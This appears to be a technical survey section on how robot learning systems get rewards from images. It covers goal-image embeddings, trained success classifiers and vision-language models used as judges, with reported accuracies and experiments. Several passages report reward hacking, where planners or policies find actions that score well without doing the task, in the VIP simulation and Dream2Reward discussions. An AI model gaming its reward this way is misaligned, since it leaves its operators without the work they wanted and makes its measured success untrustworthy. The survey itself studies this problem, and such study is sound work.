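| Place toy melon on plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The two VIP policies used the same image features and recordings, so the difference between them comes from the reward. With ten trials, nine successes against five could be luck, but nine against two on the towel is unlikely to be. An embedding trained only on the robot recordings produced no successes, which suggests that the human video was essential.

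None of these policies practised on the robot, so they could not learn to exploit errors in the reward. An experiment in simulation tested the reward harder by having a planner choose the actions that scored best. When the planner considered more action sequences at each step, success with VIP rose to 44%. Success with the other embeddings often fell, because the planner found actions that scored well without doing the task.

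VIP's distance between two images is also the same in both directions, even though spilling beads takes a second and picking them up takes minutes. Ma and colleagues did not find that this symmetry hurt performance in their tests.

### LIV: words in place of the photograph

Someone has to finish the task before they can photograph the result as a goal image. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, removed this requirement by training an image encoder and a text encoder that share one latent space. They started from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and trained it further on about 90,000 annotated clips of people in kitchens. The reward has the same form as VIP's, except that a sentence embedding can replace the goal image embedding.

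In videos of robots, which LIV's training data did not include, the distance to a text goal fell less smoothly than the distance to an image goal. In simulation, a planner using text goals succeeded on 1.3% of attempts at one set of kitchen tasks and 29.7% on a second benchmark. Further training on recordings from each simulator raised these figures to 20.0% and 55.2%. The real-robot tests used LIV's embeddings as input to imitation policies, not as a reward, so they do not show how well a robot would learn from LIV's text-based distances.

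### Comparing the object instead of the scene

All of these methods reduce a whole image to one embedding, in which a small object can get lost. An alternative is to find the object first. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), a robot learns to bring an object into good view, and part of its reward is

$$r = 1-\tanh(10\,D/1000),$$

where $D$ is the distance in pixels between the centre of the detected object and a target region. This term is 0.24 at 100 pixels and 0.80 at 20 pixels. Unlike the count of differing pixels, it keeps rising as the object approaches, and the arm's position does not affect it unless the arm hides the object. It does depend on the object detector, and the project had to discard recordings in which the detector mislabelled objects.

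For some tasks, the important change is to the object's surface. *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress* (2025) describes SPARTA, a method that needs no demonstrations and computes rewards for tasks such as mashing a banana or coating bread. At each step, the robot receives a reward for the area it has newly transformed, plus a bonus once more than 95% of the object has changed.

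In their survey, Liang and colleagues note that progress estimates can respond to changes that an overall similarity score averages away if they are based on tracked object masks (outlines that mark which pixels belong to an object) or, as in HiRE, on examples of both successful and failed states. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a small network to rank states in the same order as a hand-written reward would. The network takes a text goal and image features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model that is kept frozen. Larger models such as Robo-Dopamine, which compares two states of an attempt, also still use goal images. The survey tested 27 reward models but not VIP or LIV, so its results do not show how much these newer designs improve on those two.

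### Where image distances still fail

A photograph shows one acceptable result, but most tasks have many. A folded towel, for example, can lie anywhere on the table. For each of their robot tasks, Ma and colleagues averaged VIP's embeddings of the final frames from all the demonstrations, which works if those frames are similar. If a cup may go on either of two shelves, the average embedding lies between those of the two results, and the image closest to it may show the cup on neither shelf. Measuring the distance to the nearest of several goal images would avoid this but require more photographs. Some tasks, such as stirring a pot of soup, have no useful goal image because the scene may look the same before and after.

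Changes unrelated to the task can also affect the distance. If the sun comes out or someone moves a mug, every later image may be further from the goal photograph. If the change adds the same amount to all later distances, it affects VIP's reward only at the step when it happens, but it affects every later comparison with a fixed success threshold. Training with two cameras taught Sermanet and colleagues' embedding to ignore some changes in lighting and background, and object masks remove much of the background.

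The distance to the goal can also increase during a necessary detour. A gripper that has slipped on a drawer handle must back away before it can grasp again, and Liang and colleagues note that this retreat can look like lost progress when measured by a distance between embeddings. In Ma and colleagues' robot recordings, 24% of steps increased VIP's distance to the goal. A temporary setback matters little if the learning algorithm uses the reward from the whole attempt, since the later approach makes up for the lost reward. But training for the real-robot policies weighted each action by its immediate reward, so actions in a detour received less weight.

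*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of problem by comparing changes instead of positions. Its model learns from successful demonstrations to predict how the embedding should change next, and the reward depends on whether the actual change matches the prediction in direction and size. A retreat could then earn reward if the demonstrations contain similar ones. Zhang and colleagues report less reward hacking and better policies, including on real robots.

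Using a distance to detect success also requires a threshold, and latent distances have no physical units to guide the choice. A value of 0.8 might correspond to a puck 1 cm from its target in one scene and 6 cm in another. Even when distance is measured in centimetres, the right threshold depends on the task. Nair and colleagues' average error of 4.5 cm, with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm, might count as success for clearing a table but not for loading a rack. The sensible way to set a threshold is to collect images of successes and failures and find the value that best separates them. A designer could also use those labelled images to train a classifier to recognise success directly.

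## Success classifiers trained for one task

A success classifier is a neural network that takes camera images of the scene and outputs the probability that the task is done. It learns from images a person labelled as successes or failures. The success images can show many acceptable results, whereas a goal photograph shows only one. The network learns from the failure images which differences matter.

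A widely reused recipe comes from HIL-SERL, a system in which a person helps a robot learn by reinforcement. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used HIL-SERL to train robot arms on twelve tasks, including assembling a shelf and fitting parts to a computer motherboard.

### From button press to reward

In one HIL-SERL task, an arm inserts a RAM card into its slot. An operator first steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a 3D joystick, while two cameras on the wrist record images. Each image is labeled 1 if the operator is pressing a button to mark the card as fully inserted, and 0 otherwise. A typical task needs 200 success images and 1,000 failure images, which take about five minutes to collect. At ten images a second, they amount to two minutes of recorded motion.

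The software crops each image to the relevant area and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. A small image network called ResNet-10, already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, converts the image into a list of features. Two further layers turn the features into a probability of success $p_i$ for image $i$. With $y_i$ as the label and $N$ as the number of images, training minimises the cross-entropy

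$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

A successful example adds 0.11 to the loss if the network gives it a 0.9 probability of success, and 2.30 if the network gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes influence training the most. HIL-SERL's classifiers needed only 100 training iterations.

During reinforcement learning, the program runs the classifier on new images at every step. The reward is 1 if the predicted probability of success passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, and a success ends the episode. For tasks with a gripper, Luo and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty for each gripper action to discourage needless opening and closing.

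Discounting still favours speed. In HIL-SERL's RAM task, the trained policy took 4.8 seconds on average to insert the card, and an imitation policy took 8.3 seconds. With the task's discount factor of 0.97, a success at the faster time is worth nearly three times as much as one at the slower time.

Methods differ in how they turn the probability into a reward. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of HIL-SERL, defines the reward as $\log p$, while *SymmGrid* (2026), which uses SERL as its baseline, describes a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5. The choice matters for attempts that are far from success. If $p$ rises from 0.1% to 1%, the logarithm increases by 2.3, although both values mean that the task is not done, while the thresholded reward stays the same.

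Checking for success at every step gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. Suppose it mistakes 1% of failure images for successes and its errors are independent. In a 100-step attempt that never succeeds, the chance of at least one false reward is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring images look alike. Most failed attempts may therefore trigger no false reward, while a few kinds of failure trigger one nearly every time.

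### What makes a classifier reliable

HIL-SERL's classifiers scored between 95% and 99% on evaluation images. Those figures are less impressive if the evaluation images have the same mix of successes and failures as the training images, because labeling every image a failure would then score 83%. An accuracy of 95% on 1,200 images with that mix means 60 errors, and their effect on training would depend heavily on which images they fell on. If all 60 were on failure images, the false-positive rate would be 6%, and if all were on success images, the false-negative rate would be 30%.

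Camera placement is the first decision, because training cannot recover what the image does not show. One check is whether a person could judge the outcome from the same image. Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) found in *MT-Opt* that people often could not when they had only one camera, so they gave their detector two extra side views that the policy never received. HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough* suggests using a separate camera for difficult cases, or several zoomed-in crops from one camera. For plugging in a USB cable, the classifier used its own crop from a side camera. Cropping also removes irrelevant parts of the scene that the classifier might otherwise learn to rely on.

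The failure images need to include near misses. If every one showed the RAM card high above the board, the network could tell success from failure by the gripper's height, and would then reward a card resting beside the slot. The walkthrough recommends recording the card half inserted, right next to the slot, and pressed into the wrong part of the motherboard. For the USB cable, the failures include a perfect insertion into the wrong port.

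Accidental differences between the successes and failures can mislead the network in the same way. To prevent this, Kalashnikov and colleagues filmed successes and near misses in pairs. In one video a person moved around a plate that always had something on it, and in the next they moved an empty plate. The person's hands and the background appeared in both, so the network could not use them to tell success from failure. The person then changed the lighting, objects and background and filmed another pair, repeating this for about 30 minutes per task.

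Some mistakes appear only once the classifier is in use. HIL-SERL's operators get an early chance to see them when they record demonstrations, because the classifier decides when each demonstration ends. If an episode ends while the card is still in the air, the walkthrough advises recording more failures of that kind and retraining. It strongly recommends this over moving the threshold, which affects every other image as well. (Retraining can also continue while the policy learns.)

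The proportion of failures in the training data also affects the classifier's scores. A well-trained classifier would rate an image equally typical of successes and failures at 0.5 if it had learned from equal numbers of each, but at 0.17 if it had learned from 200 successes and 1,000 failures. Extra failures therefore make the classifier less likely to report success, besides covering more ways to fail. The walkthrough suggests two to three times as many failures as successes, and RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, a guide to a newer training framework, uses three to one. Kalashnikov and colleagues instead balanced the two classes during training.

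Finally, the outcome has to be visible in a single frame. MT-Opt was limited to tasks that a detector could judge from the last image of an attempt. A flipped object in mid-air may look like a success and then land outside the pan, and a Jenga tower can topple after the block has come out. Requiring several positive frames in a row, as with the spinning valve, would help in these cases, but not with tasks such as stirring soup, where the classifier would need frames from earlier in the attempt.

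### What the classifier contributed

Luo and colleagues report that each of the twelve HIL-SERL policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. The table shows nine of them alongside the success rates of imitation policies. For most tasks, the imitation policy learned from about as many human demonstrations and corrections as the HIL-SERL policy but received no reward. It learned from 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for object flipping.

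| Task | Classifier's cameras | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Success with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert RAM card | 2 wrist | 97% | 1.5 h | 29% |
| Pick up and insert USB plug | 1 side | 96% | 2.5 h | 26% |
| Press cable into clip | 2 wrist | 97% | 1.25 h | 95% |
| Mount top of shelf | 3 side | 95% | 1 h | 35% |
| Fit car dashboard panel | 2 wrist, 1 side | 98% | 2 h | 41% |
| Hand object to other arm | 1 side | 99% | 2.5 h | 79% |
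| Fit timing belt | 2 side | 96% | 6 h | 2% |
| Flip object in pan | 1 wrist | 97% | 1 h | 46% |
| Whip block from Jenga tower | none (person judged) | – | 1.25 h | 8% |

The classifier could not have produced these results alone. Luo and colleagues trained policies without demonstrations or corrections on the RAM, dashboard and flipping tasks, and none succeeded. A robot that never gets the RAM card into the slot only receives rewards of 0, so it has nothing to learn from. Policies trained with 200 demonstrations but no corrections succeeded 48% of the time on the RAM task, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on flipping.

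Human help makes the sparse reward useful by bringing the robot to places where it can receive it. The walkthrough advises letting the arm move randomly for 20 to 30 steps, guiding the card close to the slot, and leaving the policy to practise the insertion. It also suggests helping often enough that at least a third of early episodes end in a reward. However, Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because this makes the value function overestimate how well the policy will do.

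On the same three tasks, imitation reached success rates of 29%, 41% and 46%, so reinforcement learning with the classifier added between 54 and 71 percentage points. Nobody compared the classifier with an exact sensor on the same task, so the effect of its errors is unknown. They may have lengthened training, but they do not seem to have made the final policies much worse. The computer booted after the robot ran the motherboard policies in sequence, which is evidence of success that does not depend on a classifier.

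SERL's policies needed less help on easier tasks, learning from 20 demonstrations with no corrections. Routing a cable into a clip took 31 minutes of training, and moving an object between two bins took 105 minutes for two policies, one for each direction. Classifiers provided the reward for both tasks, and the policies succeeded in all 100 trials. A third task, inserting a component into a circuit board, did equally well with a reward based on the gripper's position.

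Other laboratories have used the recipe on their own equipment. In *HACTS*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a UR5 arm to close a rubbish bin. Their classifier learned from 200 success images and about 1,000 failure images, taken by a front camera and a wrist camera. An episode ended when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85 or after 200 steps. After 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with human corrections, success rose from 50% to 80%, and the average attempt fell from 32 steps to 19. The gain in success is only three attempts out of ten, which is weak evidence that the recipe works as well elsewhere.

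Single-task classifiers are still used alongside larger models. RLinf's *Reward Model Guide* lists both an image classifier and vision-language models as options. The documentation for LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, includes HIL-SERL's reward classifier, with a default threshold of 0.5.

### One detector for twelve tasks

MT-Opt was an earlier attempt to share a success detector between tasks. Seven robot arms at Google practised twelve tasks, such as lifting any object, lifting a toy carrot, and placing food on a particular part of a plate. One network detected success for all twelve. Its inputs were the final images of an attempt and a code for the task, and its output became a reward of 0 or 1.

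Sharing a detector across tasks made each label more useful. An image of a lifted carrot is a success for "lift carrot" and "lift anything", but a failure for "lift banana". The detector could also relabel old attempts for new tasks, so an attempt in which the robot picked up a carrot by chance could be used to train "lift carrot". Relabeling also made errors more harmful, because one misclassified attempt could enter the training data of several tasks with the wrong reward.

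Kalashnikov and colleagues tested the detector by holding back every image from one robot. This is a harder test than holding back random images, because the training data then includes nothing from that robot's cameras or surroundings. False-positive rates were between 0% and 2%, and false-negative rates between 0% and 10%. False-positive rates were sometimes higher on images from other tasks, such as 9% for lifting the toy milk carton.

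Even a low false-positive rate matters when success is rare, as it usually is when a policy is just starting to learn a task. The test set for lifting a bottle had 430 successes and 6,042 failures. With a false-negative rate of 5%, the detector would find about 409 of the successes. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also count about 60 failures as successes. Roughly one in eight of the attempts it counted as successes would be false.

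This reliability required about 5,000 labelled images per task, four times as many as HIL-SERL uses. The robots worked in three locations over 16 months, and people kept labelling new images as the lighting, background and robot behaviour changed. The resulting policy had an 89% success rate at general object lifting and averaged 58% across the twelve tasks. The detector's errors may have contributed to the lower figure, but so may the fact that some tasks had far less training data than others.

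### Learning from successes alone

Collecting examples of failure takes care, and some research tries to do without them. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) starts from observations of the finished task. Its method, recursive classification of examples, directly learns how likely an action is to lead to success later, without the usual step of training a classifier on the observations and using its output as a reward.

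It does train a classifier $C(s,a)$, but one that predicts the future from a state $s$ and an action $a$. The odds $C/(1-C)$ represent the discounted probability of future success, and for a perfect classifier they satisfy

$$\frac{C(s_t,a_t)}{1-C(s_t,a_t)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}{1-C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})}\right],$$

where $e_t=1$ means that the task is done at step $t$. The first term on the right plays the part of a reward. Nobody knows its value, so training uses the success examples in its place.

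In each update, the classifier's target is 1 for the success examples. For a step from the robot's own experience, the program computes the odds $w$ at the next step and sets the target to $\gamma w/(1+\gamma w)$. If $w$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 0.33, which corresponds to odds of 0.495. A step that leads towards success gets slightly lower odds than the step after it, and a step that doesn't lead towards success gets a target near 0. The policy learns to choose the actions with the highest $C$.

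The method depends on an assumption about how people gathered the examples. Suppose a robot may put objects on a high or a low shelf, and 80% of the success examples show the high one because people find it convenient. In the robot's recorded experience, its arm is near the high shelf 10% of the time and near the low one 40% of the time. The method divides each shelf's share of the success examples by its share of the recorded experience, which gives 8 for the high shelf and 0.5 for the low one. It would therefore treat the high shelf as 16 times as likely to count as success, even though both are equally acceptable.

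The calculation is correct only if the person visited the two shelves as often as the robot did. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier methods made the same assumption without stating it. They also derive a worst-case version, meant to make the policy reach many of the success examples and not just the easiest ones. Their experiments suggest that collecting new data during training brings the ordinary method close to this version.

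In simulation, with 200 success examples per task, the method outperformed several others that learn a reward first. Given exact positions instead of images, it learned to pick objects from a bin and hammer a nail, while the others made no progress on either task. From images, it learned to reach for objects of varying sizes and clear an object off a table, but it struggled with harder tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues also found that its predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. A real robot would probably still need a separate detector to decide when to stop and count how often the policy succeeds.

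### A new classifier for every task and scene

HIL-SERL's classifiers are quick to train, but each covers only one narrow task. Assembling the shelf took three policies and fitting out the motherboard took four, each with its own reward. Collecting data takes only five minutes per task, so 200 tasks would take about 17 hours, plus the time to find and fix errors. Repeating this work whenever the scene changes is the greater burden.

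With so few images from one workcell, a classifier is unlikely to learn which changes are irrelevant. Evening light can alter every pixel. A bumped camera can shift the slot out of the fixed image crop, and a RAM card of a different colour may look unlike any of the 200 successes. Kalashnikov and colleagues added artificial shadows, rotations and brightness changes to their training images but still had to label new images when conditions changed. Luo and colleagues did not test HIL-SERL in unstructured environments.

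These limits may be acceptable in a factory cell with fixed lighting and cameras. But a robot that works in many homes would need new labels for each kitchen, unless its detector could recognise success from the instruction alone.

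## Vision-language models as judges of finished attempts

A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and a text instruction, so one model can judge many tasks. Switching from a RAM card task to towel folding requires only a new instruction, whereas a single-task classifier would need about 1,200 new images. The VLM already knows what towels look like and roughly what "folded" means from training on large collections of pictures and text. Its judgments may still be too inaccurate to train a robot, and their accuracy varies widely between models, robots and prompting methods.

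### Three ways to read an answer

Suppose a robot has just tried to put a lid on a pot. A program sends the VLM a few frames from the attempt, the instruction "put the lid on the pot", and a question such as "Had the robot completed the instruction by the last frame?" The VLM writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities.

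The program can turn this output into a reward in three ways:

- It can read a text verdict and give 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
- It can ask for a graded score. A lid sitting crookedly on the rim might get 4 out of 5.
- It can skip the written reply and read the probability of the token "yes".

A text verdict works with any VLM, but a "yes" with a probability of 51% looks the same as one with 99%. The token probability distinguishes the two and lets the designer choose a threshold, though some commercial services do not provide it.

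In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, an early VLM, to give text answers to questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" Human raters marked the frame, if any, at which each recorded attempt succeeded. A program cut the recordings into seven-second clips, kept eight frames of each, and labeled a clip "yes" if it ended in success. Training changed the layers that process images but not the language layers.

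The verdicts on separate clips were then combined into one verdict on the attempt. For gear insertion, an attempt counted as a success if the first clip was a "no" and the last a "yes", so an attempt that began with the gear already in place did not count. For tasks in a simulated household, a "yes" on any clip was enough. That rule suits tasks where the result does not last, but a mistaken "yes" on any clip can produce a false positive for the whole attempt.

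Flamingo outperformed detectors built for each setting in tests with unfamiliar instructions, camera angles or distracting objects. It performed worse on first-person videos of people's everyday activities. It also needed a lot of training data, including 546,887 recorded attempts for the household version.

### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

Large collections of robot video consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on successes could minimise its error by calling every attempt a success. Lee and colleagues faced this problem when they built RoboReward from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. They wanted a model that grades the end of an attempt from 1 to 5. The right-hand column below shows their scale applied to the lid.

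| Score | State at the end of the attempt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | The lid is still on the table |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The lid has moved slightly towards the pot |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The lid is leaning against the pot |
| 4 | Right place and intent, one minor requirement unmet | The lid is on the pot but crooked |
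| 5 | Every requirement met | The lid closes the pot |

They produced the missing low-scoring examples from successful videos in two ways. One, relabelling, keeps the video and changes the instruction. One model describes the video in detail, a second proposes instructions that the video would satisfy only partly or not at all, and a final check rejects doubtful examples. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Since the images are identical, a model can score the two examples differently only by using the instruction.

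Clipping ends the video early but keeps the same instruction. A clip that stops while the pepper is still in the gripper shows an unfinished attempt. Training on such clips teaches the model not to count a promising start as a success.

Lee and colleagues also included RoboArena, a set of policy evaluations on one robot platform with natural failures and human scores. Their labelling process was too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so they used the labels it produced to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM. The larger fine-tuned model, RoboReward 8B, has 8 billion parameters. Unlike Du and colleagues, they froze the image layers and trained the language layers.

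The 4-billion-parameter version was trained on three sets of data to test what the artificial failures contributed. The error is the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, so a model that is always off by one has an error of 1.

| Training data | Error on full benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
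| Without clipped or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |

If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2, so 1.450 is very poor. However, most of the failures in the rest of the benchmark came from the same relabelling and clipping as those in the training data, so the model may partly have learned how that process creates failures. Training on these artificial failures made almost no difference on RoboArena's natural ones. They seem to help a judge cover many robots and instructions, but this comparison does not show that they help it recognise the failures a real policy makes.

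The benchmark has 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, and a person checked every label. Among 22 models, RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error at 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The average error was 0.811 for GPT-5, 0.851 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which came eleventh. Errors varied widely between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another, and RoboReward 8B's reached 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot. A laboratory that chooses a judge from the ranking could easily get one that does badly on its own robot.

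The average error also weights mistakes only by size. Scoring a crooked lid as 5 instead of 4 counts the same as scoring an untouched lid as 2 instead of 1, but only the first mistake makes a failed attempt count as a complete success.

In the real-robot experiments described earlier, Lee and colleagues used RoboReward 8B without training it further on either task. The resulting policy did nearly as well as one trained with human rewards at opening the drawer, but less well at placing the toy monkey. The person scored each finished attempt 0 or 1, while the models scored it from 1 to 5, so differences between human and model rewards could reflect the scale as well as accuracy. RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 used the same scale, so the comparison between them avoids this problem. Training with RoboReward 8B rather than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 led to eight more successes in 20 trials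 on the monkey task and seven more in 20 on the drawer task.

### TOPReward: the probability of "True"

Openly available VLMs tend to do badly when asked to write down a percentage of progress. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the difficulty lay in writing numbers and not in understanding video. Their prompt shows the video, states that the robot in it completes the instruction, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward at step $t$ is

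$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to step } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

The method needs no training. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed more between successes and failures than any other token's did. They also tried measuring the probability of the instruction's words given the video, but this worked less well. They suspect this is because an apple in view makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

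One experiment tested whether the score depends on the instruction by pairing 150 successful videos with the right instructions and then with wrong ones. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop in probability from about 19% to 0.6%. The difference is large, but 19% is low for a successful attempt. A threshold of 50% would reject many successes, so users would have to set the threshold from labelled attempts.

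For success detection, Chen and colleagues combined two scores with equal weight. The first measures how much the advantage of "True" over "False" grows between the early and late parts of the attempt. Like Du and colleagues' rule about the first clip, it gives little credit for a task that was already done at the start. The second is the advantage of "Yes" over "No" when the model is given the whole video and a direct question.

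The test used 279 attempts, 150 successful and 129 failed. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the detector's AUROC was 0.965. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the 19,350 pairs of a success and a failure, the detector put about 680 in the wrong order. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.939, and Robometer, which was trained to detect success, reached 0.930. AUROC measures only the ordering, so a detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors if the threshold for calling an attempt a success is badly chosen.

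Chat products wrap each message in a template that marks who is speaking, and adding such a template could make the method's scores much worse. Gemini's interface requires one, which may partly explain why the method worked less well with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chen and colleagues also used increases in the score to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations. On six tasks with a small robot arm, the resulting policies completed 40.7 out of 60 trials, counting partial completions, compared with 28.7 for ordinary imitation. This is encouraging, but the policies, like those in the robot tests of VIP, learned from fixed recordings and so had no chance to exploit errors in the score.

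### Demo2Reward: rewriting the instruction

VLMs that haven't been trained for success detection often report success too readily. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes the same bias in success detectors, citing work by Navasardyan and colleagues. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL on a simulated task of moving a can and found that it counted 26.1% of clips in which the task was unfinished as successes. It tended to do so as soon as the gripper had picked up the can.

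Demo2Reward improves the wording of the VLM's instruction before the robot starts to practise, without changing the model itself. It needs three to ten demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is done. Each demonstration supplies many test clips, because a program can cut it off after every step. A second VLM then receives a demonstration, the current instruction and examples of wrong verdicts, and proposes a new instruction. If the new wording scores better on the clips, it replaces the old one. The search makes 100 such attempts.

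The score for an instruction is

$$\text{score} = \text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the detector correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished ones that it correctly accepts. The small weight on TPR makes avoiding false positives the priority. For the can task, the scores work out as follows:

| Instruction | False positives | Successes detected | Score |
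|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 100% | 0.749 |
| After the search | 0% | 68.8% | 1.007 |
| Any wording that always produces "no" | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

As the last row shows, this formula scores a useless instruction only 0.007 below the best one found, and a search that reaches such an instruction rarely recovers. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran ten searches per task, using two models to propose the wording, and kept the best result.

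The new instructions describe objects and specify what must be visible at the end, such as a mug fully under the coffee machine. Some also list what to ignore. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM identified the stick as red when it was next to the gripper. That wording helps this model with this camera view, but could easily cause errors with another model.

The 0% false-positive rate in the table was measured on the same demonstrations that guided the search, so false positives may be more common in new attempts. The unfinished clips are all beginnings of successful attempts, so none of them shows a dropped can or a can in the wrong bin. A policy in training will produce plenty of both.

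Even so, the rewritten instructions helped policies learn, raising success rates on four simulated tasks by up to 40% over the original wording. RoboReward did not produce a useful policy on any of the four, perhaps because it had been trained on videos of real robots.

The real-robot test used a Franka arm to put a lid on a pot. Gumbsch and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations and ran the search on ten of them. They then trained policies with three rewards: a hand-written success criterion, the VLM with the original instruction, and the VLM with the rewritten one. The original instruction caused frequent false positives and produced a much weaker policy. After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the rewritten instruction had a 20% higher success rate and did about as well as the one trained with the hand-written criterion.

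These are averages over three runs of one task, so they are weak evidence about other tasks. They fit the idea that false positives are more harmful than false negatives, since the method misses many successes in order to avoid rewarding failures. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the wording may stop working if the scene looks different from the demonstrations. In that case, a user could repeat the search with a few new recordings, which is less work than labelling 1,200 images.

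### RoboJev and unfamiliar robots

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released an open success detector with 27 billion parameters in October 2026. It receives ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. Like TOPReward, it reads the probability of an answer token, but after training on 52,598 attempts. If $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the logits for "true" and "false", the probability of success is very nearly

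$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_0)/T}}, \qquad T = 0.9.$$

The constant $T$ adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy on validation data. If the logit for "true" is higher by 2, the formula gives 90%, compared with 88% if $T=1$.

The training data again included shortened videos and mismatched instructions. Other models labelled 10,216 attempts from public datasets. An attempt was kept only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reached the same verdict, each with at least 90% confidence, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not contradict it. This avoids human labelling, but RoboJev learns any mistake that all the models make.

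The table gives AUROC for RoboJev, for the model it started from, and for GPT-6 Astra, which received only four frames.

| Test attempts | Number | RoboJev | Starting model | GPT-6 Astra (four frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm, all tasks | 268 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.987 |
| SO-101 arm, two tasks not in training | 80 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.987 |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | 459 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.862 |

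Training helped on the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appeared in the training data. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successes and on failures, rose from 88.1% to 95.2%. On unfamiliar robots, the model ranked attempts slightly better before training than after. That difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that training on 52,598 attempts helped in new settings.

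RoboReward 8B, by contrast, had a lower error on its benchmark than the model it started from (0.665, down from 0.892). The two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues tested on new task descriptions drawn from the same datasets as the training examples, so the robots and scenes were often familiar. Chen's test is closer to installing a detector on a new robot.

RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable in unfamiliar settings, where the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the SO-101. The predictions were often too low, so a threshold chosen on one robot may reject many successes on another. Chen recommends checking the threshold against labelled attempts from the new setting.

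Some attempts are hard to judge from video. A person who labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets could not decide on 65. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135, about the same as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. That figure excludes the undecided clips, but a training run has to handle every attempt, even if only by discarding it. Earlier frames help RoboJev judge attempts. On unfamiliar robots, its AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when it was given only the final frame from each camera.

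Scores from different test sets are not comparable. Robometer's AUROC was 0.930 on the 279 attempts used to test TOPReward, but 0.777 on RoboJev's 268 SO-101 attempts. TOPReward's 0.965 and RoboJev's 0.993 therefore do not show which detector is better.

RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds to judge an attempt on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It would take about 22 minutes, excluding video preparation, to judge the 5,040 attempts that would take a person fourteen hours, and would cost roughly a dollar. Chen has built the software for using RoboJev as a reward but has not yet measured how well a policy learns from it.

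### Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models

Google offers success detection as a service through its Gemini Robotics-ER (embodied reasoning) models. These VLMs plan a task and check the results, while a separate model controls the robot's movements. The newest ER model is ER 2, from July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026), is a model for controlling movement. ER 2's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists success detection among its intended uses and rules out safety-critical work.

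*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) names blocked views, poor lighting and ambiguous instructions as the main difficulties in detecting success. That version improved at combining several camera views, for example to tell when a blue pen is in its holder. Its successor, ER 2, judges continuous video instead of still images, which lets it catch spills and slips partway through an attempt, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026). Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 detected success more accurately than the other models they compared.

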